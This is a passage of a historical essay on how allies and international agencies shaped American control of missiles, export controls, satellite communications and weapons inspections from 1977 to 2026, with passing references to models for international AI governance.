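In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of western Europe but not most of the United States. The Carter administration at first saw little need for new missiles in Europe, because American submarines and long-range forces could already strike the targets those missiles would cover. It was also negotiating limits on strategic weapons with Moscow, and some Europeans feared that the limits would restrict cruise missiles useful for their defence while leaving the SS-20 unrestricted.

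A speech by the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, in London in October 1977 is the document most often cited as proof of European influence. He warned that if the two superpowers' strategic forces cancelled each other out, Soviet advantages in Europe would matter more. He wanted arms control to address the imbalance and did not ask for a particular American missile. The speech shows that an ally put the problem on the agenda, but it is weaker evidence that Schmidt chose the solution.

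NATO's decision of 12 December 1979 reflects the allies' bargaining more fully. The allies agreed to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, all American, in five European countries. They paired this with an American offer to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union, which gave the decision its name, "dual-track". They also agreed to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads from Europe. Schmidt's government insisted that West Germany not be the only non-nuclear country on the continent to accept the missiles, which made Italian participation important. It did not want control over firing them, which stayed with the United States.

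The United States had begun developing both types of missile before Schmidt spoke, but European requests strongly affected whether and where it deployed them and tied the deployment to negotiations. Carter's reversal on the neutron bomb in 1978 had also increased European leverage. Schmidt had taken political risks to support that weapon before Carter postponed its production, and the administration now wanted to show that it could lead the alliance.

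Risse-Kappen's theory fits the way the allies prepared the 1979 missile decision, through long consultations among officials who knew one another well. But the Europeans also had bargaining power, because the United States could not put land-based missiles in Europe without the consent of host governments, which depended on parliaments and voters. The Netherlands delayed its final agreement until 1985 and never received its missiles. The 1979 decision is therefore a poor case for separating the effect of shared norms from that of bargaining power.

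European governments then pressed the Reagan administration, which was sceptical of arms control, to begin the promised talks. At a NATO meeting in Rome in May 1981, the United States committed to opening them by the end of the year. That November, Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its comparable missiles. This "zero option" had support in Schmidt's party and responded to the mass protests in western Europe, but it also suited Pentagon officials who expected Moscow to refuse.

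The allies had less control once negotiations were under way. In July 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, informally worked out a compromise that would have dropped the Pershing II. Both governments rejected it. Schmidt, whose country was to host all the Pershings, learned of the proposal only afterwards and said he would have supported it. In March 1983, after European urging, Reagan offered equal, reduced numbers as an interim step. The Soviet government refused, and the first American missiles arrived in November.

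In October 1986, at Reykjavik, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed removing both sides' intermediate-range missiles from Europe and eliminating all strategic ballistic missiles. Reagan had not consulted the NATO allies about eliminating strategic ballistic missiles. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, met Reagan the next month, and their joint statement gave priority to a treaty on intermediate-range missiles and reaffirmed nuclear deterrence. The statement is direct evidence that an ally helped steer American policy back towards a narrower agreement, though Reagan's military advisers also had doubts about abolishing ballistic missiles.

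The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including all those NATO had agreed in 1979 to deploy. The treaty did not formally cover West Germany's own 72 older Pershing IA missiles, which had American warheads. Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed an obstacle by promising to dismantle them once the two superpowers had carried out the treaty. The five countries chosen to host the NATO missiles did not sign it, but they agreed separately with Washington to let Soviet inspectors visit the bases on their soil.

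## CoCom and Intelsat: technology shared under American leadership, 1949–2001

In the dispute over intermediate-range missiles, European governments could bargain because the United States needed bases on their territory. For advanced technology, the allies usually depended on the United States, because American firms had products and patents that the allies could not easily replace. The United States led two institutions that governed the use of such technology. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted what Western countries sold to communist ones. Intelsat, a consortium, owned satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. CoCom gave every member a veto, while Intelsat at first gave the United States most of the votes.

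### An embargo without a treaty

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members. By 1953 it had fifteen, including Japan, and most belonged to NATO. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that the founders had ever written their agreement down. Members had no legal duty to follow the committee's decisions. Secrecy may have helped some of them stay, because a public debate at home could have forced them to leave.

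The committee kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members argued mostly about the industrial list. A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed every other member to agree to an exception. It could still sell after a refusal by declaring a national interest, but a State Department official counted only about 12 such cases in 30 years.

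American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while western Europe's trade with eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. Through the Battle Act, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc. It never carried out the threat, and in CoCom's early years it often agreed to exceptions to avoid punishing an ally. By 1955 aid had fallen to about $2 billion, less than the value of the east-west trade.

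The embargo list shrank over the same period, from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the cuts to the end of the Korean War, easier relations with Moscow, and European pressure for more trade. The allies probably changed American policy here, but the United States also had less reason to resist them.

The consensus rule protects reluctant allies in NATO, but when CoCom considered exceptions to its bans, the rule favored the member that wanted the fewest sales, because a ban stayed in place unless all members agreed to the exception. In 1977 the committee rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of them. The rule protected the other members mainly when the committee revised its lists, because any of them could refuse to add an item.

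The United States also made the most requests, 419 of the 1,087, because its firms led the world in computers. It took longer than other members to answer requests and often missed CoCom's 18-day deadline. Some European officials and businessmen suspected that it was holding up their exports to help American competitors. Others blamed the slow American bureaucracy.

The United States also had a means of control outside the committee that no ally could match. American law still applied to American goods and technology after a foreign firm had bought them. A French company that wanted to resell an American component had to apply to Washington for a licence, just as an American company would, even if France had already won an exception from CoCom. The American list of restricted goods was also longer than CoCom's.

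That control was weaker where buyers had another supplier. In July 1978 President Carter stopped the American firm Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, and the contract went to a French company. Carter reversed his decision the following April.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded the other CoCom members to allow no exceptions, according to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Two years later, the United States tried to impose a much more costly restriction without the other members' agreement.

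### The Siberian pipeline

Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. NATO had prepared economic sanctions in case Soviet troops invaded, but had no agreed plan for a crackdown by the Polish government itself. On 29 December President Reagan announced American sanctions against the Soviet Union. Nephew (2019), in *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*, reports that the Europeans had about five hours' warning.

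The sanctions stopped exports of American oil and gas equipment, including General Electric rotors for compressors on a new pipeline from Siberia to western Europe. The pipeline would roughly double western Europe's imports of Soviet gas by 1988, to about 30 percent of the gas used in West Germany, France, Italy and Spain. American officials feared that Moscow would use this dependence to divide NATO. The Europeans wanted an alternative to Middle Eastern oil and needed the jobs from equipment orders. They pointed out that the gas would supply only 5 or 6 percent of western Europe's energy.

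At first, Reagan did not apply the ban to contracts European firms had already signed. The State Department offered to leave those contracts alone if the allies made credit more expensive for the Soviet Union, but the Defense Department opposed any such deal. After talks with France broke down, Reagan extended the ban on 18 June 1982 to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American licences.

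According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the legal basis was a requirement in American technology contracts since the early 1950s that foreign buyers follow American rules on sales to third countries. In 1982 the United States claimed this authority over the main compressor makers in Britain, West Germany and Italy, and over Alsthom-Atlantique in France. Alsthom could make the components itself under a General Electric licence, so the only obstacle to its selling them was a contract. The United States still claims this kind of authority over some advanced chips made abroad.

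The companies began to comply, but their governments stepped in. On 2 August Lord Cockfield, the British trade secretary, forbade four firms to obey the embargo, which he called "repugnant in international law", according to Hansard (1982). He also complained that the United States was still shipping large quantities of grain to the Soviet Union. France threatened to requisition the factory of the American-owned company Dresser France if it did not fill its order.

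Later that month the freighter *Borodine* left Le Havre for the Soviet Union with three compressors. The United States barred all American exports to Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, a leading French contractor (Papers Past, *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*). About a week later, Treasury Secretary Donald Regan conceded that the penalties had been too sweeping and limited them to oil and gas equipment.

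Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. In his address (Reagan Library, 1982), he said that a new agreement on trade and credit made them unnecessary and called it "a victory for all the allies". But the British and French foreign ministers said that he had acted unilaterally, and France dissociated itself from the agreement. Minutes published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation support the ministers on the pipeline sanctions. They show that four days before the announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz told the National Security Council that the allies had been careful not to discuss those sanctions in the talks. The United States got a promise to monitor Soviet borrowing, but it had wanted to stop or delay the pipeline. In the next six months, European firms signed Soviet contracts worth $1.5 billion.

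Nephew, a former American sanctions official, argues that the Reagan administration expected companies to give in and did not foresee that their governments would overrule them. Each government that defied the ban also made it easier for the next to do so. The penalties also hurt American suppliers, and members of Congress began to consider legislation to lift them. American intelligence studies further weakened the case for the ban by suggesting that the Soviet Union would find other ways to get the technology.

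The allies did better than Britain had over Suez because they already had most of what they needed. In 1956 Britain needed dollars that only the United States could provide in time, whereas in 1982 the factories and engineers were in Europe, under European law. American opinion was also more divided than it had been over Suez, so Bures's finding that allies needed partners inside the American government fits the pipeline dispute too, although this time the allies were also united. Their veto in CoCom did not help them against the ban, which was an American regulation that the committee had never voted for.

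CoCom survived the quarrel because its members still wanted to keep military technology from the Soviet Union. In January 1988 they agreed to enforce the embargo more strictly and to shorten the list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*. The members found it harder to agree as the Cold War ended. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes declining support for controls on goods with civilian uses, and suggests allowing more of these exports if CoCom could check how the buyers used them. The members closed the committee in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

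### Why the United States wanted partners in space

The United States could have launched communications satellites without foreign partners. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) as a private company, though the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before the international agreement existed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised their technology was not good enough.

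Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes the American choice mainly to the Cold War. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The country was behind in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites. A shared global system would bring prestige and help spread American influence in poor countries.

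The likely alternative was a private network run by AT&T, the American telephone company. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which would need expensive ground stations because they moved across the sky. Its main market was between the United States and Europe. The government preferred satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator and need simpler ground stations. These satellites could serve countries with little money and traffic, and the American military also wanted the simpler stations.

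The United States needed other countries for everything except the satellites and rockets. Foreign governments had to build ground stations or allow others to build them. An international body allocated radio frequencies, and each country had one vote in it. The United States could have put a system in orbit without anyone's permission, but that system could not have connected calls in countries that refused to take part.

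American negotiators kept the first Intelsat talks small by leaving out the United Nations and the developing countries, partly because they feared Soviet delay and partly because the developing countries would probably want equal votes. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, so the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. Voting shares followed expected international telephone traffic, but the formula also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share.

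### What the United States could do with 61 votes

The governments signed interim terms in August 1964. The treaty's annex, in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists the American share as 61.0 percent. Members that joined later could receive at most 17 percent in total, which reduced all founders' shares proportionally, so the American share could not fall below 83 percent of 61.0, or 50.6 percent. Forethought puts the share at 60.1 percent and the guaranteed minimum at 50.5.

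In 1964 the western European states together had 30.5 percent, including 8.4 for Britain and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. Canada had 3.75 percent, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, for a total of 8.5.

The governing committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If it failed, it took ordinary decisions by a majority of votes cast. The United States could win these votes alone, provided members with another 8.5 votes attended. Fourteen subjects needed a larger majority, including satellite types, budgets, large contracts, launches and charges. On these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5, so a proposal needed 73.5 votes. For some early decisions, the required margin fell to 8.5 after 60 days.

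| Decision | Votes needed in 1964 | What the United States needed from others | Could a united Europe block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | More than half of those cast | None | No |
| The fourteen listed subjects | 73.5 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Some early decisions, after 60 days | 69.5 | 8.5 | Only with Canada, Japan or Australia |

The United States could block any proposal, because all the other members together had only 39 votes, but it needed partners to pass one on a listed subject. With Canada, Japan and Australia it had 69.5 votes, four short of the number required. Britain, France or West Germany could each supply those four votes alone, so Europe could block a US proposal only if all three refused to support it.

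After 60 days Europe lost even this collective veto, because the United States and its three non-European partners had exactly the 69.5 votes they needed. But all three partners had to agree. If Japan refused, the United States needed two votes from Europe, which either Italy or Switzerland could provide. With only Britain's support, the United States would have been one-tenth of a vote short. The smaller margin therefore gave more bargaining power to Canada, Japan and Australia as well as to the United States.

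The 60-day rule applied only to the choice of satellites for the first global network and to budgets, contracts and launches for the network's first two phases. These were the decisions the United States cared about most. Later improvements to the system still needed the full 12.5-vote margin.

New members also weakened the European veto on the listed subjects. Once they held about 4.4 percent of the votes, they could join with Canada, Japan and Australia to supply the 12.5 percent that the United States needed from other members, without any European votes. At their 17 percent limit, the new members could supply it alone. The United States expected developing countries to be easy to persuade, so it could hope to gain partners even as its own share fell.

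Forethought reports that the committee took most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may still have mattered, since members who knew they would lose had little reason to force a vote. The United States also had influence through COMSAT, the American company that managed the system. COMSAT recommended the type of satellite, drafted the budgets, collected the members' money and chose contractors, though contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval. The other members could reject COMSAT's recommendations, but they depended on it to prepare them.

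### The smaller American share after 1973

The 1964 treaty required the United States to call a conference on permanent terms. Talks began in February 1969 and ended in May 1971 after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, regardless of how much the country used the system, so the United States could no longer win a simple majority alone. Intelsat took over management from COMSAT in a transition that lasted until 1979. A new assembly gave each member government one vote. The agreements also set out a procedure for members to create separate satellite systems, which the interim terms had ruled out.

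The promise to renegotiate helps explain why the United States negotiated, but it does not explain the result. The treaty guaranteed every party a chance to help shape policy but did not specify a vote share. It also kept the interim terms in force until permanent ones replaced them, so a government that wanted to keep its majority had good reason to delay. According to Forethought, American officials tried to prolong the interim period as long as possible. The parties missed the treaty's January 1970 target date for the permanent terms by three years.

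Growing European capability explains more, though in 1971 it was still largely a prospect, and regional systems did not compete seriously with Intelsat until the 1980s. In 1964 both sides had expected that the American lead would shrink and that Europe would then be able to ask for more. The dispute over separate systems is the best evidence that European capability mattered. The United States wanted to keep the ban on them, and a state would bargain for the right to build a rival system only if it expected to be able to build one.

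The United States could also give way because it had already achieved its main Cold War aims, so controlling Intelsat's next decisions mattered less to it than controlling the first ones had. Intelsat had chosen geostationary satellites and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union set up its rival, Intersputnik, only in 1971, and it stayed small.

Forethought presents the outcome as a trade in which the United States gave up later influence for speed and early control. The interim terms fit this account well, especially the 60-day rule, which applied only to the early decisions. But US resistance to separate systems shows that it did not give up everything willingly. The most likely explanation is that the United States had planned to lose some control, and Europe's improving prospects made it lose more than it wanted.

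Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Domestic systems began to compete with it in the 1970s and regional ones, such as Europe's Eutelsat, in the 1980s. In the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over its telephone traffic between major centres. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and because it had to charge all customers the same rates, poor countries also paid less. By then, the rich members had cheaper alternatives, and the United States no longer needed satellites to win support against the Soviet Union. With little backing left from the developed countries, Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

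## Weapons inspectors and the great powers, 1957–2026

CoCom and Intelsat managed technology among countries that were mostly on the same side. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had both Washington and Moscow as members since it opened in 1957. Its inspectors examine countries that may be lying to them, and their findings are useful only if other governments believe no great power dictated them.

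### An agency both superpowers could accept

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency to the United Nations in December 1953, several years after the Baruch Plan failed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026) reconstructs the bargaining from the agency's archives. The United States drafted a statute with seven other countries and gave it to the Soviet Union in July 1955. Twelve governments, including the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, agreed on a text in Washington in 1956.

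The new agency threatened the superpowers far less than Baruch's Authority would have. It did not take over mines or ban bombs. The IAEA statute let it inspect its own projects and whatever else the governments concerned asked it to inspect. It was to report violations to the Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto.

The United States and the Soviet Union also had reason to worry about other countries' reactors. In 1954 Molotov warned Dulles that power reactors would produce bomb material for whoever ran them. By 1968 the two governments had worked out the main terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each of these members declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras.

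The treaty puts no such duty on the five members it recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Each has volunteered some civilian sites for inspection but keeps inspectors out of its weapons plants. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and accept inspectors only at particular sites. IAEA safeguards therefore bind the strongest members less than the rest. The United States gave up little by supporting inspection, since the inspectors would mostly visit other countries. An "IAEA for AI" could not copy this arrangement if it were meant to examine the leading states' own training runs.

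### Who runs the IAEA

A Board of Governors makes most decisions between the annual conferences of all member states. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of the 35 members for their nuclear technology, and the conference elects the other 22 to represent the world's regions. Each member has one vote. The budget needs two-thirds of those voting, and most other matters need a simple majority, so no state has a veto.

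At the 1956 talks, India's delegate feared that the industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. The United States and its security-treaty partners held 15 of the first Board's 23 seats, while the Soviet Union and its allies held three. According to Mayhew, the Soviet delegation complained in 1961 of the West's "automatic voting majority" and wanted the seats divided equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. The Soviet Union did not get this, but it remained a member. Other members could outvote it on the Board, but the Board could not send inspectors to a Soviet plant without Soviet consent.

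The statute forbids the director general and the staff to take instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them. The Board appoints the director general for four years, with the conference's approval. Members pay according to a scale based on the UN's, which makes the United States the largest contributor, at roughly a quarter of the regular budget.

A member loses its vote only when it owes two years' contributions, so a large contributor can withhold money for a long time before facing a penalty. In 1982, the conference rejected Israel's credentials in a dispute over Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor. American delegates walked out, and the United States withheld its money until the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

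### UNSCOM and its borrowed staff

After American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, inspectors found a secret nuclear-weapons programme that the IAEA had missed, because its routine visits covered only the sites Iraq had declared. The Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm. It gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

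UNSCOM at first depended on governments for most of its money, equipment and staff. According to Global Policy Forum, it had no budget within the UN system and relied on contributions, especially from Washington, until it began to receive a share of Iraq's oil revenue in the late 1990s. An interviewee in a United Nations oral history recalls American laboratory equipment, British computers, French protective suits and German helicopters. Governments also supplied and paid the professional staff, while the UN paid only secretaries, accountants and other support workers. UNSCOM's deputy head, Charles Duelfer, explained in *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Sutterlin, 2000) that he was on loan from the US State Department.

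UNSCOM benefited from borrowing government experts, since most people who understood chemical weapons or missiles worked for governments. With their help, it destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and exposed a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied. But it also needed intelligence to find what Iraq was hiding, and the agencies that could supply that intelligence had their own aims.

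UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites with remote cameras. For the first few years inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in 1996 UNSCOM began transmitting the pictures to Baghdad. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence agencies had used the new system, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to tap Iraqi microwave signals, whose narrow beams were hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites.

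American officials had already admitted that January to receiving intelligence from the inspectors. They called it a byproduct of the weapons search and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, reportedly believed otherwise. The Institute for Public Accuracy quotes a *Washington Post* article in which his confidants described evidence that inspectors had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the regime.

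The byproduct explanation is plausible because the Iraqi security units that hid weapons also protected Saddam, so anyone tracking the weapons would learn about his guards. But the same knowledge could also help choose bombing targets, which was the most serious allegation Time described. UNSCOM would have had to control what its experts passed to their governments to keep the two uses apart. It had little power to do so while those governments paid the experts and would employ them again afterwards.

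UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. Iraq refused to let it return, and disarmament inspections stopped for almost four years. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for years, so the spying reports did not cause this breakdown, but they gave Iraq a much better argument for keeping UNSCOM out. Inter Press Service reported that the damage to the inspectors' credibility made it impossible for Washington and London to insist on the old arrangement.

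### UNMOVIC and the invasion of Iraq

In 1999 a UN panel on Iraq recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible and that inspections serve only the Security Council's resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). According to the Washington Institute, the United States helped soften the resolution to meet French and Russian concerns, but France, Russia and China still abstained.

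In its plan for UNMOVIC, the United Nations (2000) singled out UNSCOM's reliance on staff whom national governments had lent and paid. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked under UN contracts, and Iraqi oil revenue covered the costs. Its head, Hans Blix, was a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA for sixteen years. He accepted tips from intelligence services but insisted that information flow only to the inspectors. When the inspectors arrived in Baghdad in November 2002, he said that he could not rule out spies on his team and would order any he found to leave.

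The White House was already certain that Iraq had weapons for the inspectors to find. Its spokesman said on 9 January 2003, "We know for a fact that there are weapons" (quoted in SourceWatch, *United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*). UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections, some of them at places American intelligence had suggested. In February Blix told the Security Council that his teams had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. In March the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He also said that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

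Neither man declared Iraq innocent. Blix complained in January 2003 that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and he said repeatedly that it had not accounted for many old weapons. American officials treated those gaps as evidence of hidden stocks, while Blix considered them unresolved and asked for more months to investigate. The United States and its partners invaded on 20 March. Duelfer, the former deputy head of UNSCOM, led the American search for the weapons and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had had no stockpiles.

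The inspectors had resisted pressure from the strongest member of the Security Council and had been right, but this did not stop the war. Their reports may have made the war harder to justify. The United States and Britain wanted a further resolution but gave up when they could not find enough votes. France had also threatened a veto, which would have defeated the resolution even with enough votes. The United States then suffered politically for acting without the resolution.

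### The removal of José Bustani

While the dispute over Iraq was building, the United States removed the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the 1997 ban on those weapons. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare treaties with AI in mind and note that the OPCW's founders modelled it on the IAEA. Unlike the IAEA's safeguards, the chemical ban applies equally to the great powers, which had to declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection.

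José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first director-general. Its members had reappointed him without opposition in 2000, a year before his first term ended. Early in 2002 the American government accused him of mismanagement and confrontational conduct and asked for his resignation. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, because membership would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the case for war. American officials denied it. His explanation fits the timing, but the OPCW also had a budget crisis, which late American payments had helped cause.

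In March 2002, an American motion of no confidence in the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, failed in the executive council. The United States then called a special conference of all members, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Removal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so the abstainers could have saved him by voting against it, but few governments wanted to oppose the organisation's largest contributor over one official.

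Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment complaints against many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful. The judges said an international official could not be independent if member states could end his term whenever they lost confidence in him. They awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 for moral injury, but by then the OPCW had a new head. The ruling confirmed that a fixed term is a legal protection, but the case also showed that a determined majority of member states can end a term early at modest financial cost.

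The United States had less success against ElBaradei. It opposed a third term for him at the IAEA, and *The Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that American officials had listened to his telephone calls, seeking material to use against him. The Board reappointed him in 2005 after Washington dropped its objection. ElBaradei had wide support among European and developing countries, and the failure to find weapons in Iraq had improved his reputation. Differences in the rules do not explain the contrast with Bustani, since both men depended on votes by member states.

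### Staff, money and intelligence

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid the inspectors | Their own governments | The UN | The agency |
| Main source of money | Gifts, later Iraqi oil revenue | Iraqi oil revenue | Compulsory contributions from all members, plus gifts |
| Intelligence | Shared in both directions | Accepted from governments, not traded | Accepted from governments, alongside the agency's own sources |

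Independent funding seems to have mattered less than independent staff. UNSCOM was drawing on Iraqi oil revenue during its last years, when American agencies were reportedly using its relay system. This funding did not change who employed the inspectors or who supplied the equipment. UNMOVIC changed the employment contracts and the rule on sharing intelligence at the same time, so its record does not show how much each change contributed. Each change probably depended on the other to work. A ban on inspectors passing information home is hard to enforce when their employers are there, and a UN contract does little good if the organisation itself exchanges secret information for intelligence leads.

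UNMOVIC's test in Iraq also lasted less than four months, and an undiscovered spy would leave no trace in the public record. But the new rules plainly removed an easy objection. In 2003 American officials could call UNMOVIC slow or naive, but no government could say that it worked for another country's intelligence service.

Inspectors can also rely less on governments' intelligence by collecting more evidence themselves. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025 and kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running. With commercial images, the agency can check a tip from Washington without asking Washington for more pictures. The images cannot show what is inside a building, so the agency still depends on the inspected state for access.

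### Iran and the lost inspections

Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its nuclear work and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018. Wasil and colleagues point out that Iran kept to the agreement at first, as the IAEA verified, and reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. As in 2003, the United States went ahead with its decision despite the inspectors' findings.

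On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iranian officials have treated this sequence as evidence that the agency served the attackers, but the finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites that inspectors had been investigating for years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. During the bombing, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, which did not help the case for war.

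The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the text of a later IAEA report published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak, describes what happened next. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. By then inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, as Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities.

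On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, which passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The remaining member could not vote because it owed the agency money, according to Daily Sabah's *Nuclear watchdog refers Iran to UNSC for first time in 2 decades*. The western countries needed votes from well beyond their own group, so the United States did not simply dictate the result. But Russia and China can veto any Security Council penalty, and Crisis Group analyst Ali Vaez called the move "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

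Iran accuses the IAEA of "politically influenced reporting". The charge fits the Board better than the inspectors, because Board members are governments and vote as governments. Iran also says that the agency failed to condemn the attacks, a complaint it used to justify suspending cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi has told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law and the agency's statute, but he stated this as a general principle, and the agency has imposed no penalty on the United States or Israel.

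Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran for the gap in inspections reverses cause and effect. He is right about how the gap began. Before the strikes, inspectors could measure Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. They put it at about 440 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if enriched further. Because of the strikes, inspectors no longer knew where this material was. But the strikes do not fully explain why the gap has continued, because Iran has also refused to say what happened to the material.

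Grossi answers that nothing in the safeguards agreement allows a state to suspend it. He told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In his report of 13 November, he acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation". He wrote that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. He did not say that Iran had diverted any. He has also said that he sees no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged plants.

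*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's November meeting. In the previous quarter, the IAEA had inspected only Iran's undamaged Bushehr power plant. Grossi proposed gradual technical steps that would let inspectors return. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had already ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The IAEA cannot promise Iran either of these things, because both depend largely on the United States.

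## NATO from the Balkan wars to the American drawdown, 1992–2026

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, but NATO's members kept the alliance and over the next twenty years used it in wars that did not threaten their survival. An ally could stay out of these wars without endangering itself, and the United States could more easily manage without a reluctant ally.

### Bosnia and Kosovo

When war broke out in Bosnia in 1992, Britain and France sent soldiers as UN peacekeepers, while the United States sent no ground troops. In May 1993 Secretary of State Warren Christopher toured European capitals with a plan to arm the Bosnian government and bomb the Bosnian Serbs. Britain and France refused, because the Serbs could retaliate against their peacekeepers, and Washington dropped the plan. For two years the allies with soldiers at risk restrained a mostly American air force. They agreed to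 heavy bombing only in the summer of 1995, after Bosnian Serb troops had murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica.

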